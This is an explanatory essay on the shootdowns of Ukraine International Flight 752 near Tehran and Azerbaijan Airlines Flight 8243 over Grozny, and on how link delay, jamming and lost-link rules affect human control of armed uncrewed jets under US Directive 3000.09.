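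Iran's account alone is weak evidence. Its officials denied for three days that a missile had hit the aircraft, bulldozers cleared wreckage before foreign investigators could examine it, and its civil inquiry excluded the military's conduct from its scope. Canada also had an interest in the findings, since 55 of its citizens had died and it was seeking reparations, and outsiders cannot check its classified sources. But the Canadian team stated where it lacked evidence, and it accepted Iran's claim that the operator fired without approval, even though that claim helped the operator's superiors.

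### When the person at the weapon loses contact

Iran's rules required human approval at both the launcher and the command post before a missile was fired. If Iran's account is right, the operator was under orders to get the command post's approval, but the launcher could fire without it.

He could not infer anything about the target from 20 seconds without a reply, because the command post might have been busy, might have been considering his report, or might never have received it. At 06:14:39 he had no more reason to think the contact was hostile than when he sent the report, unless it had since moved in a way that looked hostile, and Iran has released no evidence that it did.

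Armed forces have a reason to keep launchers able to fire without approval from above. If launchers needed that approval, an enemy could disable every one of them by cutting its communications, and attackers usually strike air defences first. An operator who believes that a missile is coming at his own vehicle may also think that waiting for approval would get him killed.

Near an airport, though, there is more reason to hold fire than to shoot. By the same calculation as for a hijacked airliner, an operator defending 20 people would have to be about 90 per cent sure that the object was a missile. He is unlikely to be that sure with one uncertain radar track and no answer from his superiors. If the missile might kill 1,000 people, he could fire on much weaker evidence, so commanders have to decide beforehand what a crew should do when communications fail, based on what the crew is defending.

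They can also send information before contact fails. Iran's military had taken over approving airline departures about two hours before the shootdown. Iran's *Factual Report* of July 2020 shows that the air defence coordination centre received the request for Flight 752 at 05:53:48 and cleared it. The military therefore knew about the flight 18 minutes before it took off. Canada could not find out whether anyone passed this on to the launcher's crew.

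A list of expected departures would still have been useful after the link failed. It might not have been enough, because the misaligned display showed the airliner in the wrong part of the sky. But an operator who knew that an airliner was about to take off, and saw no second contact where it should have been, would have had a reason to suspect his display.

Civil controllers could have identified Flight 752 immediately, but they seem not to have known that the military was about to attack it. When a pilot approaching the airport told the tower that he had seen missiles, the surprised controller questioned him and then tried repeatedly to reach the flight.

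### Flight 8243 over Grozny

Ukrainian drones had attacked Grozny at least twice in the weeks before Christmas 2024, and they attacked again in thick fog on the morning of 25 December. Flight 8243, an Embraer 190, had left Baku, Azerbaijan, at 07:55 local time.

About 40 minutes into the flight, the crew reported losing satellite navigation. The position broadcasts that let the public follow the aircraft stopped at about the same time. Russia had been jamming satellite navigation signals to throw drones off course, and jamming affects every receiver within range, including an airliner's.

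At 09:16 the crew reported a control failure, which they blamed on a bird strike. Passengers had heard an explosion, and fragments had injured some people in the cabin. At 09:22 the crew reported that the hydraulic system, which moves the control surfaces, had failed. The pilots were probably steering mainly by changing the thrust of the two engines.

The pilots asked to divert to Mineralnye Vody and then to Makhachkala, both in southern Russia. Controllers told them not to try to land at Makhachkala because of the weather. Azerbaijani officials later alleged that Russia had refused them permission to land at any of its airports, in the hope that the aircraft would fall into the Caspian Sea and the evidence would be lost. Nobody has published proof of that motive, and the weather was bad. The pilots crossed the Caspian instead and tried to land at Aktau in Kazakhstan. The aircraft hit the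 ground 3 kilometres from the airport at 10:30, 74 minutes after the first report of damage. Both pilots died, but 29 people survived.

### Findings, admissions and settlement

The Kremlin first blamed a bird strike, according to Global Voices' *‘Foreign metal objects’ led to the crash of Azerbaijan Airlines flight* (2025). Kazakhstan's preliminary report of February 2025 instead described damage from metal objects that entered from outside. Azerbaijan's transport ministry said the report did not support the theories of a bird strike or an exploding oxygen cylinder, and that both engines had worked normally until the incident, according to Kun.uz's *Azerbaijan responds to Kazakhstan’s report on the AZAL plane crash* (2025).

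In December 2025 Kazakhstan's investigators said parts of a warhead had "presumably" caused the damage. They said they could not establish where the warhead came from, according to OC Media's *Kazakhstan’s interim report finds ‘warhead elements’ caused Azerbaijan Airlines crash*. Azerbaijani officials had already said that the wreckage contained fragments of a missile from a Pantsir-S1, a Russian short-range air defence system.

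Three days after the crash, President Vladimir Putin apologised that the incident had occurred in Russian airspace, but did not say who was responsible. On 9 October 2025 he acknowledged that a Russian air defence missile had damaged the aircraft, and promised compensation. He suggested that the missile had exploded several metres away, reasoning that a direct hit would have brought the aircraft down at once.

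On 15 April 2026 the two foreign ministries announced a settlement that included compensation (Петрова, 2026, *Россия и Азербайджан договорились о компенсациях за крушение самолета AZAL*). Their joint statement attributed the crash to an unintentional air defence strike. Russia's foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, later said that the two countries had settled every question about the crash, according to Radio Azattyk. Kazakhstan's investigation was still under way on 1 May, according to Caucasian Knot's *Kazakhstan's Ministry of Transport has not closed its investigation* (2026).

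None of these findings explains why the missile crew fired. In July 2025 the Azerbaijani website Minval published a statement attributed to the Russian battery commander, which it had received in an anonymous letter. In it, the officer says that communications were poor, that fog kept him from seeing the aircraft, and that he fired two missiles on an order from the Defence Ministry. Nobody has authenticated the statement. If it is genuine, the error differs from the one near Tehran, because the crew received an order from far away but not the information that could have stopped the attack.

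### How jamming can make an airliner look hostile

Jamming aimed at drones removes some of the evidence that distinguishes an airliner from a drone. Suppose, to use invented figures, that a contact near Grozny has a 10 per cent chance of being a drone, and that without jamming 99 per cent of drones and 1 per cent of airliners fail to broadcast a position. A missing broadcast is then 99 times as likely from a drone as from an airliner, which raises the probability of a drone to 92 per cent. If jamming stops every aircraft from broadcasting, a missing broadcast is equally likely from either, and the probability stays at 10 per cent. A crew that does not know about the jamming, or does not allow for it, may still believe the probability is 92 per cent.

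Jamming also makes an airliner harder to guide. In fog, pilots without satellite navigation may need more help from controllers or more than one attempt to land, so they spend longer near the defended area and may stray from the expected path.

These effects may have contributed to the attack on Flight 8243, but there is no public evidence that they caused it. Controllers could still talk to the crew, and a transponder can reply to radar without satellite navigation. The battery's own radar could have measured the aircraft's position and speed. It isn't known whether the battery used position broadcasts or had a communications link to the civil controllers.

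The same jamming could mislead a fighter pilot sent to hunt drones, particularly one who fires at a radar contact in cloud.

### Why the airspace stayed open

Before attacking the bases in Iraq, Iran's military assessed the risk that its own air defences would misidentify an airliner. According to the Government of Canada, the military rated the risk "very high" for flights crossing the Iraqi border, "high" on four western air routes, and "low" for departures from Tehran. It reasoned that it would have too little time to redirect aircraft near the border, whereas each departure from Tehran would need military approval. Controllers stopped using the western routes at about 05:15.

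The Canadian team objected that nobody could predict when or where the United States would strike. Commanders had put launchers beside the airport, which also suggests they thought the area might be a target. The "low" rating depended on every launcher receiving information about departures and every crew identifying its contacts correctly.

Iran may have had other motives for leaving its airspace open. Some relatives of the victims and media commentators suspected that it wanted to avoid financial panic, which the team could neither confirm nor rule out. Closing the airspace in advance might also have warned the United States of the attack, but that reason would no longer have applied once the missiles landed, four hours before Flight 752 took off.

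International rules require states to manage dangers to civil aircraft and warn airlines of them, but they did not require Iran to close its airspace, because governments have never agreed on when a state must do so. Iran published no warning before the shootdown. The American aviation authority banned American airlines from Iranian airspace at 03:40, citing the risk of misidentification, but Ukraine was not on its distribution list.

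If Iran had stopped departures at 02:00, Flight 752 and the eight airliners that left before it would have stayed on the ground and been delayed by some hours. Aircraft already on their way to Tehran would have needed to divert or land under close control, but Iran could have stopped departures without solving that problem first.

Russia seems to have closed the airspace around Grozny too late. Two days after the crash, the head of Russia's civil aviation authority said authorities had closed the area because drones attacked as the airliner was about to land. Azerbaijan's president, Ilham Aliyev, accused Russia of failing to close it in time. Russia has not explained why it let the flight continue towards a city that drones had attacked repeatedly that month. Frequent drone attacks do make closures difficult, since an airport that shuts at every alarm may hardly operate.

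A closure before 07:55 would have kept Flight 8243 in Baku. After the crew reported losing satellite navigation, controllers still had about 40 minutes to send the aircraft back while it was undamaged.

Closing airspace can increase the danger to airliners already in it, because missile crews who know it is closed will expect any remaining contact to be hostile. Controllers therefore need to give the air defences the position of every airliner still inside, and missile crews need orders to hold fire along each airliner's route until it has left or landed.

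## Controlling an armed aircraft from far away or from nearby

The person who decides whether an uncrewed aircraft fires communicates with it over a radio link, and armed forces can choose how far away that person is. A crew in a ground station can fly the aircraft by satellite from another continent, or a fighter pilot can direct it from a few dozen kilometres away. If the link fails, the aircraft is cut off from the person who authorises it to fire, much as the missile operator near Tehran had lost contact with his command post when he fired on Flight 752.

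A shorter link has less delay and often resists jamming better. These advantages help someone steering an aircraft much more than someone deciding whether to shoot at one.

### A Predator against a MiG-25, December 2002

On 23 December 2002 an Iraqi MiG-25 fighter attacked an American Predator, a slow propeller-driven drone, over southern Iraq. The Predator's crew, in a trailer on the ground, fired back. The US Air Force had needed only 91 days to get the Stinger, a small heat-seeking missile, certified for the Predator's defence, according to TWZ (2023). CBS News' *Iraqi Jet, U.S. Spy-Plane Dogfight* describes a video in which the trails of the two missiles cross before the Iraqi missile hits the drone.

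CBS News reports that the Predator's missile had a shorter range than the MiG's and fell short. TWZ says the MiG fired from too far away for the Predator's Stinger to lock on to the fighter's heat, and that the Stinger followed the hot exhaust of the Iraqi missile instead. Neither explanation involves a slow radio link. The Predator flew at less than 100 miles (160 kilometres) an hour, so it covered only about 20 metres in half a second, and even a pilot aboard could not have dodged or outrun the MiG.

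It is unclear where the crew sat that day, and therefore how much delay it faced. CBS News' *The Predator* describes crews working from a trailer hundreds of miles from the aircraft. Crews also had a narrow view. TWZ compares flying the Reaper, the Predator's larger successor, to looking through a "soda-straw". *Iraqi Plane Shoots Down American Predator Unmanned Aircraft* (Rhem, 2002) reports that on the day of the loss, Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld would say only that officials assumed the Iraqis had shot the drone down.

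PBS NewsHour's *Unmanned U.S. Plane Shot Down Over Iraq* (2002) reports that nobody died in the shootdown and that the United States lost a drone worth $3.7 million. A crew that risks only a machine can hold fire while it checks a contact. But its commanders may also be more willing to provoke a fight. TWZ's writer had heard that American crews used Predators as bait to lure Iraqi fighters into the no-fly zone, until one day a drone turned to meet them. That account is second-hand, but commanders would be much less likely to use a crewed aircraft this way.

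### Directing uncrewed jets from an F-22

On 21 October 2025, the pilot of an F-22, a single-seat stealth fighter, used a tablet in the cockpit to direct an uncrewed MQ-20 Avenger jet in flight over a data link between the two aircraft. The drone's maker, General Atomics, announced the flight in *GA-ASI Lockheed Martin and L3Harris Collaborate on Crewed-Uncrewed Teaming Flight Test* (2025). Lockheed Martin (2025), which builds the F-22, called the controls "simple and intuitive". Both companies sell the equipment, so their praise is weak evidence about how it would work in combat.

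*GA-ASI and USAF demonstrate manned-unmanned teaming with F-22 and MQ-20* (EDR Magazine) describes another exercise, announced in February 2026, in which an F-22 pilot told an MQ-20 to change its route, patrol an area and engage an airborne threat. The US Air Force then moved on to collaborative combat aircraft, uncrewed jets designed to fight alongside crewed fighters under a pilot's direction. In the summer of 2026, crewed fighters flew next to two types of these jets without controlling them. *F-22 Controls Collaborative Combat Aircraft In Flight For The First Time* (D'Urso, 2026) reports that in early October an F-22 pilot gave "high-level tactical directives" to one of them, the YFQ-44A. The drone's own software turned these into manoeuvres and simulated combat tasks.

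DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, had proposed this division of labour in a plan under which a person may choose targets and weapons while software handles the details of manoeuvre (quoted in Moscioni, 2025, *Autonomous Drones Will Not Replace Fighter Pilots, They Will Be Their Wingmen*). In a later test, software from the company Shield AI flew several collaborative combat aircraft in formation and carried out tactics for combat beyond visual range (Stassis, 2026, *First-ever Collaborative Combat Aircraft fly in formation, demonstrate air combat maneuvers*). With software like this on board, the operator does not have to send steering commands over the link.

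### How long the signal takes

Radio waves travel about 300,000 kilometres a second. A geostationary satellite stays about 36,000 kilometres above one point on the equator. A picture sent through it from an aircraft to a distant crew travels about 72,000 kilometres, which takes 0.24 seconds, and the crew's reply takes as long again. Even if the crew reacted instantly, the aircraft could not respond to an event until at least 0.48 seconds after it happened. Over a direct radio link of 150 kilometres, the picture and reply together take about a thousandth of a second.

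Real drones have had much longer delays. SatNews (2009) gives a delay of 2 seconds for American drones controlled by satellite. The commander of a Predator squadron in the Gulf region spoke of a 6-second satellite delay, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. These figures may measure different things, since a delay can cover only the time the command takes to reach the aircraft or also the time the picture showing its effect takes to return.

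The table shows how much closer two aircraft get during each delay if they fly towards each other at a combined speed of 600 metres a second.

| Link | Delay | Distance closed |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line, 150 km | 0.001 s | 0.6 m |
| Low-orbit satellite network, typical | about 0.05 s | 30 m |
| Geostationary satellite, travel time only | 0.48 s | 290 m |
| Drone by satellite, SatNews | 2 s | 1.2 km |
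| Predator by satellite, Air & Space Forces Magazine | 6 s | 3.6 km |

Distance accounts for only a small part of the longest delays. A crew on another continent may need a cable to reach the satellite's ground station, but light travels through glass fibre at about 200,000 kilometres a second, so 10,000 kilometres of cable adds only 0.1 seconds to the round trip. Most of the remaining delay comes from equipment that compresses, encrypts and relays the signals. Air & Space Forces Magazine reported that technicians at Holloman Air Force Base in New Mexico cut the lag between a pilot's input and the aircraft's response by up to four seconds when they replaced a copper-wired ground terminal with a fibre-optic one. That is about eight times the minimum delay through a geostationary satellite.

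Slow equipment can delay communication even when the controller is nearby. If several aircraft take turns transmitting on one data link, each may wait far longer than a millisecond for its turn.

Low-orbit satellites remove most of the delay that geostationary ones cause. A signal relayed by a satellite 550 kilometres overhead needs less than 0.01 seconds for the round trip, though routing through a real network usually raises this to a few hundredths. In 2026 General Atomics announced that an F-35 had controlled an MQ-20 over a low-orbit link, according to MOAA's *Air Force Puts Afterburners on Drone Wingman Development*. A crew on the ground could use the same kind of link. With good equipment at both ends, the nearby pilot's advantage might be only about a tenth of a second.

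### Steering and consent

In a dogfight, two fighters turn hard within sight of each other. A fighter turning at 20 degrees a second changes direction by about 10 degrees in 0.48 seconds, 40 degrees in 2 seconds and 120 degrees in 6 seconds. A remote pilot with a 6-second delay would be chasing an opponent who had already flown off in another direction.

Delay also limits how strongly the pilot can correct an error. Suppose that the aircraft's nose points away from its target by an angle *x*, and that the pilot corrects the error seen on the screen at a rate *k*. If picture and command together take *T* seconds, then

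rate of change of *x* at time *t* = −*k* × *x*(*t* − *T*).

The error shrinks steadily to zero only if *kT* is no more than about 0.37. Above that, the nose swings past the target and back before it settles, and above about 1.57 each swing is larger than the last. With a delay of 0.48 seconds, the pilot can therefore correct at a rate of up to 77 per cent of the error per second without overshooting. The limit falls to 18 per cent with a delay of 2 seconds and to 6 per cent with a delay of 6 seconds. The pilot's own reaction time lowers all three limits. Over a direct link of 150 kilometres, reaction time and equipment are practically the only limits.

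Satellite delay also makes take-off and landing harder. "The time delay is not optimal for taking off and recovering aircraft," a Predator pilot told U.S. Air Forces Central. For years, crews near the runway flew Predators and Reapers by direct radio during take-off and landing, and crews in the United States flew the rest of the mission by satellite. Automatic take-off and landing has begun to replace this arrangement, according to DVIDS, the US military's media service. Software on the aircraft makes the fast corrections, so the satellite delay is tolerable. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *MQ-9 Pilots Learn To Take Off and Land Via Satellite* reports that trainee crews have since landed two Reapers in North Dakota during missions flown entirely by satellite.

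Consent to a long-range shot requires one message instead of a stream of corrections. Suppose a contact is 60 kilometres away and closing at 600 metres a second, and a person needs 10 seconds to examine the evidence. The contact comes 6 kilometres closer in that time. The minimum delay through a geostationary satellite adds 0.3 kilometres, and a 2-second delay would add 1.2. The aircraft would meet after 100 seconds, so the satellite's minimum delay takes up less than 0.5 per cent of the time available.

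Chains of command can add far more delay than satellite links. On 11 September 2001, Vice President Cheney's first authorisation took at least 16 minutes to reach the air defence sector, about 2,000 times the minimum delay through a geostationary satellite. Removing one telephone call from the chain would speed up decisions more than moving the controller closer to the aircraft.

An aircraft's identity does not change during a half-second delay, and the drone's own sensors can keep tracking its position while the controller decides. A short delay matters more if the controller wants to stop an attack at the last moment, for example because an airliner has entered the missile's field of view. The controller may have only a few seconds to act, and a 2-second delay could use up most of them.

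### How much closeness helps against jamming

The power that reaches a receiver falls with the square of the distance. If a controller moves from 300 kilometres from the drone to 30, with the same transmitter and antennas, the signal at the drone becomes 100 times stronger. The controller could instead get the original signal strength with a hundredth of the power, which would make the transmission harder for an enemy to detect.

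Whether the drone can still understand its orders depends on how strong they are compared with the jamming:

signal / jamming = (*P*c / *P*j) × (*R*j / *R*c)² × *A*.

*P*c and *P*j are the transmitter powers of the controller and the jammer, and *R*c and *R*j are their distances from the drone. *A* is how many times better the drone's antenna receives from the controller's direction than from the jammer's. The table assumes equally powerful transmitters and an antenna that receives equally well from all directions, so *A* is 1.

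| Controller's distance | Jammer's distance | Signal compared with jamming |
|---|---|---|
| 300 km | 100 km | one-ninth as strong |
| 30 km | 100 km | 11 times as strong |
| 30 km | 10 km | one-ninth as strong |
| 300 km | 10 km | 1/900 as strong |

If the jammer stays where it is, the nearby controller's signal is 100 times stronger relative to the jamming than the distant controller's. But if the drone flies to 10 kilometres from the jammer, the nearby controller's signal becomes as weak relative to the jamming as the distant controller's was before. Jammers are likely to be ahead of the crewed aircraft, where commanders want to send the uncrewed ones.

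A directional antenna on the drone can more than make up for the controller's distance. If the antenna receives 1,000 times better from the controller's direction than from the jammer's, it picks up a controller 300 kilometres away 111 times as strongly as a jammer 100 kilometres away. That ratio is ten times what the controller at 30 kilometres gets without such an antenna. The benefit shrinks when the controller and jammer lie in nearly the same direction. An antenna that points up at a satellite can shut out most of the signal from a jammer on the ground, but the satellite's signal is weak after travelling 36,000 kilometres, and an enemy may try to jam the satellite's receiver instead.

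The drone sends pictures and sensor data back to the controller. A pilot who flies forward to be near the drone may also bring the fighter's receiver closer to the jammer. A ground station far behind the front can be better shielded from the jammer, but it receives a weaker signal from the drone.

The amount of data in a message also affects how well it gets through jamming. Suppose a video uses 2 million bits a second and an order to fire or hold fire uses 100 bits in total. If the same transmitter spreads the order over a full second, each bit of it carries 20,000 times as much energy as a bit of video, and a receiver can recover it through much stronger jamming. A controller might therefore still be able to send an approval after the video had stopped arriving. That approval would do very little to protect an airliner, because the controller would have no current evidence to check.

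A direct link also needs a clear path between the antennas. Because the Earth is curved, two antennas at heights *h*₁ and *h*₂ metres can be in radio contact up to a distance, in kilometres, of about

4.1 × (√*h*₁ + √*h*₂).

A ground antenna 10 metres high can reach a drone at 5,000 metres from at most about 300 kilometres away. CorpWatch's *Drone, Inc* gives a similar limit, about 170 miles (270 kilometres), for the direct radio used near a Predator's or Reaper's base. If the drone descends to 100 metres, the ground station can reach it only within about 54 kilometres, but a fighter at 10,000 metres can still reach it from about 450 kilometres. The fighter's longer range comes from its height rather than its closeness to the drone. Mountains can block the signal at much shorter distances, as they did over northern Iraq in 1994.

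### Danger and haste

A pilot who directs a drone from 30 kilometres away may be within reach of the same enemy as the drone. In the firing threshold, *M*, the harm from letting a hostile aircraft pass, then includes the pilot's death. For a crew in a distant trailer, *M* may be only the loss of the drone. Counted in lives alone, with 200 people aboard an airliner and one pilot at risk, the threshold is still 200/201, or 99.5 per cent. But a pilot who thinks a missile is coming may not stop to make that comparison. The distant crew has more reason to be patient, unless its drone is protecting a city or a crewed aircraft.

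People who are safe can still act hastily, though. The Peruvian general who approved the attack on the missionaries' floatplane was safe in Lima, but gave his first approval about a minute after the request. The Soviet commanders on Sakhalin were not under attack either. Distance removes the pressure of personal danger, but commanders may still hurry for other reasons, such as when the target is about to cross a border.

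A nearby pilot may not have a better view than a distant crew. An airliner 30 kilometres away is too far to recognise by eye, so both depend on the drone's sensors. The drone could fly up to the contact and photograph it without putting a pilot at risk. A 1-megabyte photograph takes 8 seconds to send at 1 megabit per second, and an officer on the ground could examine it as well as the pilot could. In 1983, Osipovich's commanders had to rely on his answers to a few questions over the radio.

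CBS News reported that live pictures from a Predator drone in Afghanistan helped the crew of an AC-130, an aircraft with heavy guns, to avoid hitting a mosque. Such pictures work best on a target that stays in view for minutes. They would be less useful against a fighter approaching from the front in cloud.

### Workload in the cockpit

A fighter pilot already has to fly, watch for threats and talk on the radio. Michael Atwood of General Atomics flew in a jet with a tablet for controlling drones and said "it was really hard to fly the airplane", let alone use its weapons and think about another aircraft. TWZ's *F-22 Pilot Controls MQ-20 Drone From The Cockpit In Mock Combat Mission* quotes him and a Lockheed Martin manager who thought tablets might be only the fastest way to begin experiments.

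The problem of overloading pilots with data while they control drones remained unsolved in December 2026. Lieutenant General Luke Cropsey, a senior officer in the Air Force's acquisition office, warned that "we risk drowning people in the data", according to *Pilots ‘Risk Drowning In Data’ When Controlling Future CCA Drones* (Trevithick, 2026). The Air Force has not decided how many drones one pilot will direct, and proposals have ranged from three to eight.

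Workload can delay a decision more than a satellite link does. Suppose that four drones each report a suspicious contact at once, that each contact is closing at 600 metres a second, and that a person needs 15 seconds to examine each one. A lone pilot controlling all four drones would decide on the last contact after 60 seconds, when it had come 36 kilometres closer. A ground centre with four controllers could examine all the contacts at the same time and decide after 17 seconds, including a 2-second link delay, when they had come about 10 kilometres closer. A single ground controller handling all four drones would have no such advantage over the pilot.

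Verney and Vinçotte (2021), in *Human-On-the-Loop*, argue for moving more decisions into the cockpit so that fighter crews can direct a battle when communications with headquarters are poor or time is short. Because a cockpit is busy, software would develop the solutions, and the crew could choose a different one or veto a step. Verney and Vinçotte accept that full human approval works better in well-staffed centres under less time pressure. Both are retired French air force officers who advise Airbus on a future combat aircraft system, so their employer has an interest in the idea.

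Their case is reasonable for a war in which headquarters may be unreachable, but weaker where airliners are flying. With a human on the loop, an attack goes ahead if the pilot is too busy to object. Hayhurst, Covas-Smith and Harris (2025), in *Data-Optimized Human-Machine Teaming With Robotic Wingmen*, warn that too much data can lead to overload, complacency and a loss of alertness, which could cause a pilot to miss the chance to veto an attack.

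Hayhurst and colleagues also find a benefit of being close to the front that is unrelated to the decision to fire. Electronic warfare specialists deployed nearby could update a drone's software directly, without using vulnerable data links. They could do this on the ground between flights, so a pilot would not have to do it in the air.

### Flight plans and civil radar

A ground centre can telephone civil controllers, look up flight plans and compare several radars, while a pilot has a few radio channels and little time to use them. If an airliner's transponder has failed, these independent checks may matter more than any advantage of a shorter link.

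The drone or fighter could receive much of this information in advance, store it as a list, and compare contacts with the list during an outage. If a record of one flight takes 200 bytes, a list of 1,000 flights contains 1.6 million bits, which a link carrying 100,000 bits a second can send in 16 seconds. The list would soon be out of date, though, because flights often leave late, as Flights 655 and 752 both did.

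Staff at a distant centre also have to use the information they can get. In Peru, controllers in the airport tower at Iquitos knew where the missionaries' floatplane was, but nobody told the command post. Connecting a ground centre to civil radar helps only if someone there is assigned to check each contact against it before anyone fires.

### What an aircraft can do when the link fails

Engineers and commanders have to decide before take-off what an uncrewed aircraft will do without orders. It usually waits for a set time first, so that a brief interruption does not end its mission. After that, it can follow one or more of these instructions:

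| Instruction | Benefit | Danger |
|---|---|---|
| Continue the last task | The mission survives a short outage | Nobody can correct a mistake |
| Circle and wait | Controllers have time to restore contact | The aircraft burns fuel and may circle near an airway |
| Climb or turn back | It may clear the horizon or leave the jamming | It may cross the path of other traffic |
| Accept orders from another controller | A person regains control | The new controller may know less about the contacts |
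| Fly home by a preset route | The aircraft is likely to survive | An enemy can send drones home by jamming them |
| Fire at contacts that meet preset conditions | It can fight despite jamming | Nobody checks whether a contact is an airliner |

The flying instructions also affect the safety of airliners. Civil controllers can plan for a drone that returns by a known route at a known height, and in the United States the drone can set its transponder to 7400, the code for a lost link. Jamming may also block its satellite navigation. It can then use inertial navigation, but the error typically grows by a kilometre or two an hour, so planners need to leave a wide margin between the route and civil traffic.

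A preset route only helps if the aircraft follows it. In September 2009 an American crew lost control of an armed Reaper drone over Afghanistan. When it flew on towards the northern border, an American F-15E shot it down.

It is harder to decide whether a drone may fire its weapons after losing contact. If it must hold fire, jamming disarms it, just as it would a missile launcher that needed approval from higher command. But if the drone may fire on its own, jamming removes the person who was supposed to protect airliners. The US Air Force has promised that the decision to release a weapon from its collaborative combat aircraft "remains exclusively with a human operator", who keeps control at all times, according to the Air Force Life Cycle Management Center's *Air Force conducts live-fire test for Collaborative Combat Aircraft program*. Because an operator cannot control an aircraft over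 a failed link, keeping this promise during an outage would mean that the aircraft had to keep its weapons locked, or use them only on a target that a person had already approved.

An approval to fire becomes less reliable with time. An airliner flying at 250 metres a second covers 15 kilometres in a minute, and could by then have entered the missile's field of view. If approvals expire after a few seconds, the drone loses some shots at real enemies but cannot fire based on information that is a minute old.

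Holding fire is less risky for a drone than for a missile crew that believes it is under attack, because the drone can turn away and nobody is aboard if it is shot down. The risk is greater when the drone is the only defence for a crewed aircraft or a city, and commanders may then want to let it fire while out of contact with its operators. They would first need to be sure that no airliner could enter the area, because no one could warn the drone if one did.

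## What the rules require of the human

American policy does not forbid a drone to fire without an operator's approval, although many people wrongly believe that Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapons, requires a human in the loop for every shot. The directive's latest public text, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), requires engineers to design weapons so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

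The directive does not define "appropriate". A pilot who approves one shot exercises judgement, and so does a commander who decides hours earlier where, when and against what a weapon may fire by itself. The phrase dates from the first edition of 2012 and is central to the American position at the United Nations, according to *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy* (2023) by Paul Scharre, who led the group that drafted that first edition. When the 2023 edition came out, the Pentagon official Michael Horowitz told Breaking Defense that it "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system".

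### The edition in force in December 2026

On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed a memorandum on AI in national security, *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (White House, 2026). It gave the Pentagon until 3 September to update the directive and ordered a review every year after that. No new edition had publicly appeared by early December, so the January 2023 text is presumably still in force. The Pentagon is also setting up a new headquarters for uncrewed weapons. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that it should begin operating by 1 October 2027.

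The memorandum calls for faster adoption of AI and for systems that people can monitor and correct, but it does not order the Pentagon to keep or drop the clause on human judgement. A week after Trump signed the memorandum, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) asked the defence secretary how he would protect American and allied forces if the revision shortened testing or limited the judgement of commanders and operators. The Pentagon had already clashed with the AI company Anthropic, which refused contract changes that removed safeguards against using its models in fully autonomous weapons, according to Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*.

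Others want the directive to cover more. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning* reports that a House committee's defence bill for 2027 would extend the directive to mission planning. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that software which selects targets and directs other weapons should itself count as an autonomous weapon. In air combat, the directive could then cover a ground centre's software that assigned targets to uncrewed jets without an operator's approval. In July 2026, Just Security published a proposal to tighten the existing definitions without an overhaul.

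### Who selects the target

Under the directive, a weapon is autonomous if, once activated, it can select and engage targets without further operator intervention. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only the individual targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has selected. A specific group can be "a particular flight of enemy aircraft", but not all aircraft of a given model. Scharre considers this the most significant clarification in the 2023 version, because the older text left people unsure how much a semi-autonomous weapon could do alone.

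The table applies these definitions to orders that a pilot might give an uncrewed jet.

| Order | Class of weapon | Senior review needed |
|---|---|---|
| Shoot down this aircraft | Semi-autonomous | No |
| Shoot down the four aircraft in this formation | Semi-autonomous | No |
| Shoot down any fighter of one model inside this area | Autonomous | Yes |
| Defend a crewed tanker against sudden attack while an operator supervises | Autonomous | No |
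| Defend yourself while an operator supervises | Autonomous | Probably not |

A jet with an autonomous mode needs the review even if its pilots normally pick each target, unless an exemption covers that mode.

In a semi-autonomous weapon, software may find, track, identify and rank contacts and choose when to fire, as long as an operator selects the targets. The weapon still meets this definition if the operator accepts the software's identification without checking whether the contact is an airliner. If the operator selects a whole formation, one mistake can destroy several aircraft, as may have happened over Kuwait in March 2026.

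The definition also covers missiles that lock on to a target after launch. Crews must use tactics that maximise the chance that the missile's seeker will find only the selected target when it switches on. This protects a nearby airliner only if the crew knows the airliner is there.

### Senior review, exemptions and waivers

The under secretaries of defense for policy and for research and engineering and the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must all approve an autonomous weapon before formal development begins. Before the armed forces put it into use, the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for acquisition and the Vice Chairman must approve it. These officials approve the weapon, not individual shots, and must verify that its design and planned use account for risks to "non-targets", which would include airliners in the same airspace.

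A substantial change to a weapon's algorithms, mission, targets or surroundings requires a new review. For example, a jet approved for a war zone without civil traffic would probably need a new approval before it could patrol near airways.

Supervised weapons that defend bases or crewed ships and aircraft against sudden or massed attacks are exempt. This exemption fits the automatic modes of Patriot and Aegis. It allows attacks only on "materiel targets", meaning equipment and not people, but Scharre counts aircraft as materiel, so the restriction does not protect a pilot or an airliner's passengers.

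The 2023 edition added an exemption for supervised weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles. Scharre points out that it does not require the attack to be sudden or massed. If "vehicles" includes aircraft, as it seems to, an uncrewed jet could have a mode for shooting down whatever threatens it, and the senior officials would not have to review it. An operator must be able to stop the weapon before it does unacceptable damage, but in air combat the operator may have only seconds to do so.

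The Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive the review in cases of urgent military need. Before 2023, three officials had to request a waiver together, but now one can. The requirement to design for human judgement still applies when the review is waived. Human Rights Watch (2023) urged the Pentagon to limit waivers and make its reviews transparent. Congress has since passed a provision on notification of waivers, which AGORA lists as *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061*.

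### When a weapon cannot do what the operator intended

A weapon must complete its attack within the time, area and other limits that the commander and operator intended. If it cannot, it must break off or obtain further input from the operator before continuing. Suppose an operator sends a jet to shoot down a particular fighter within ten minutes and inside a box 50 kilometres wide. If the fighter leaves the box, the jet must break off or obtain further input from the operator.

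The clause does not settle what the jet may do if its data link fails while the fighter is still inside the box. The previous edition of the Department of Defense directive required that semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed vehicles not pick new targets after losing communications, but the 2023 edition omits this requirement. The omission makes little difference for semi-autonomous weapons, which by definition attack only what an operator has selected. But an autonomous weapon could keep selecting and attacking targets within its limits unless its approval or orders forbid it. The Air Force's promise that a human will always decide on weapon release from its collaborative combat aircraft is stricter than the directive.

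These clauses mainly guard against weapons that don't do what their operators intend, and offer less protection when the operators themselves are mistaken about the target. The directive defines an unintended engagement as force against people or objects that commanders or operators did not intend to target. In 1983, the Soviet missile hit the aircraft that the officers on Sakhalin had selected. An autonomous weapon that followed its orders perfectly could also hit an airliner that its operators had misidentified.

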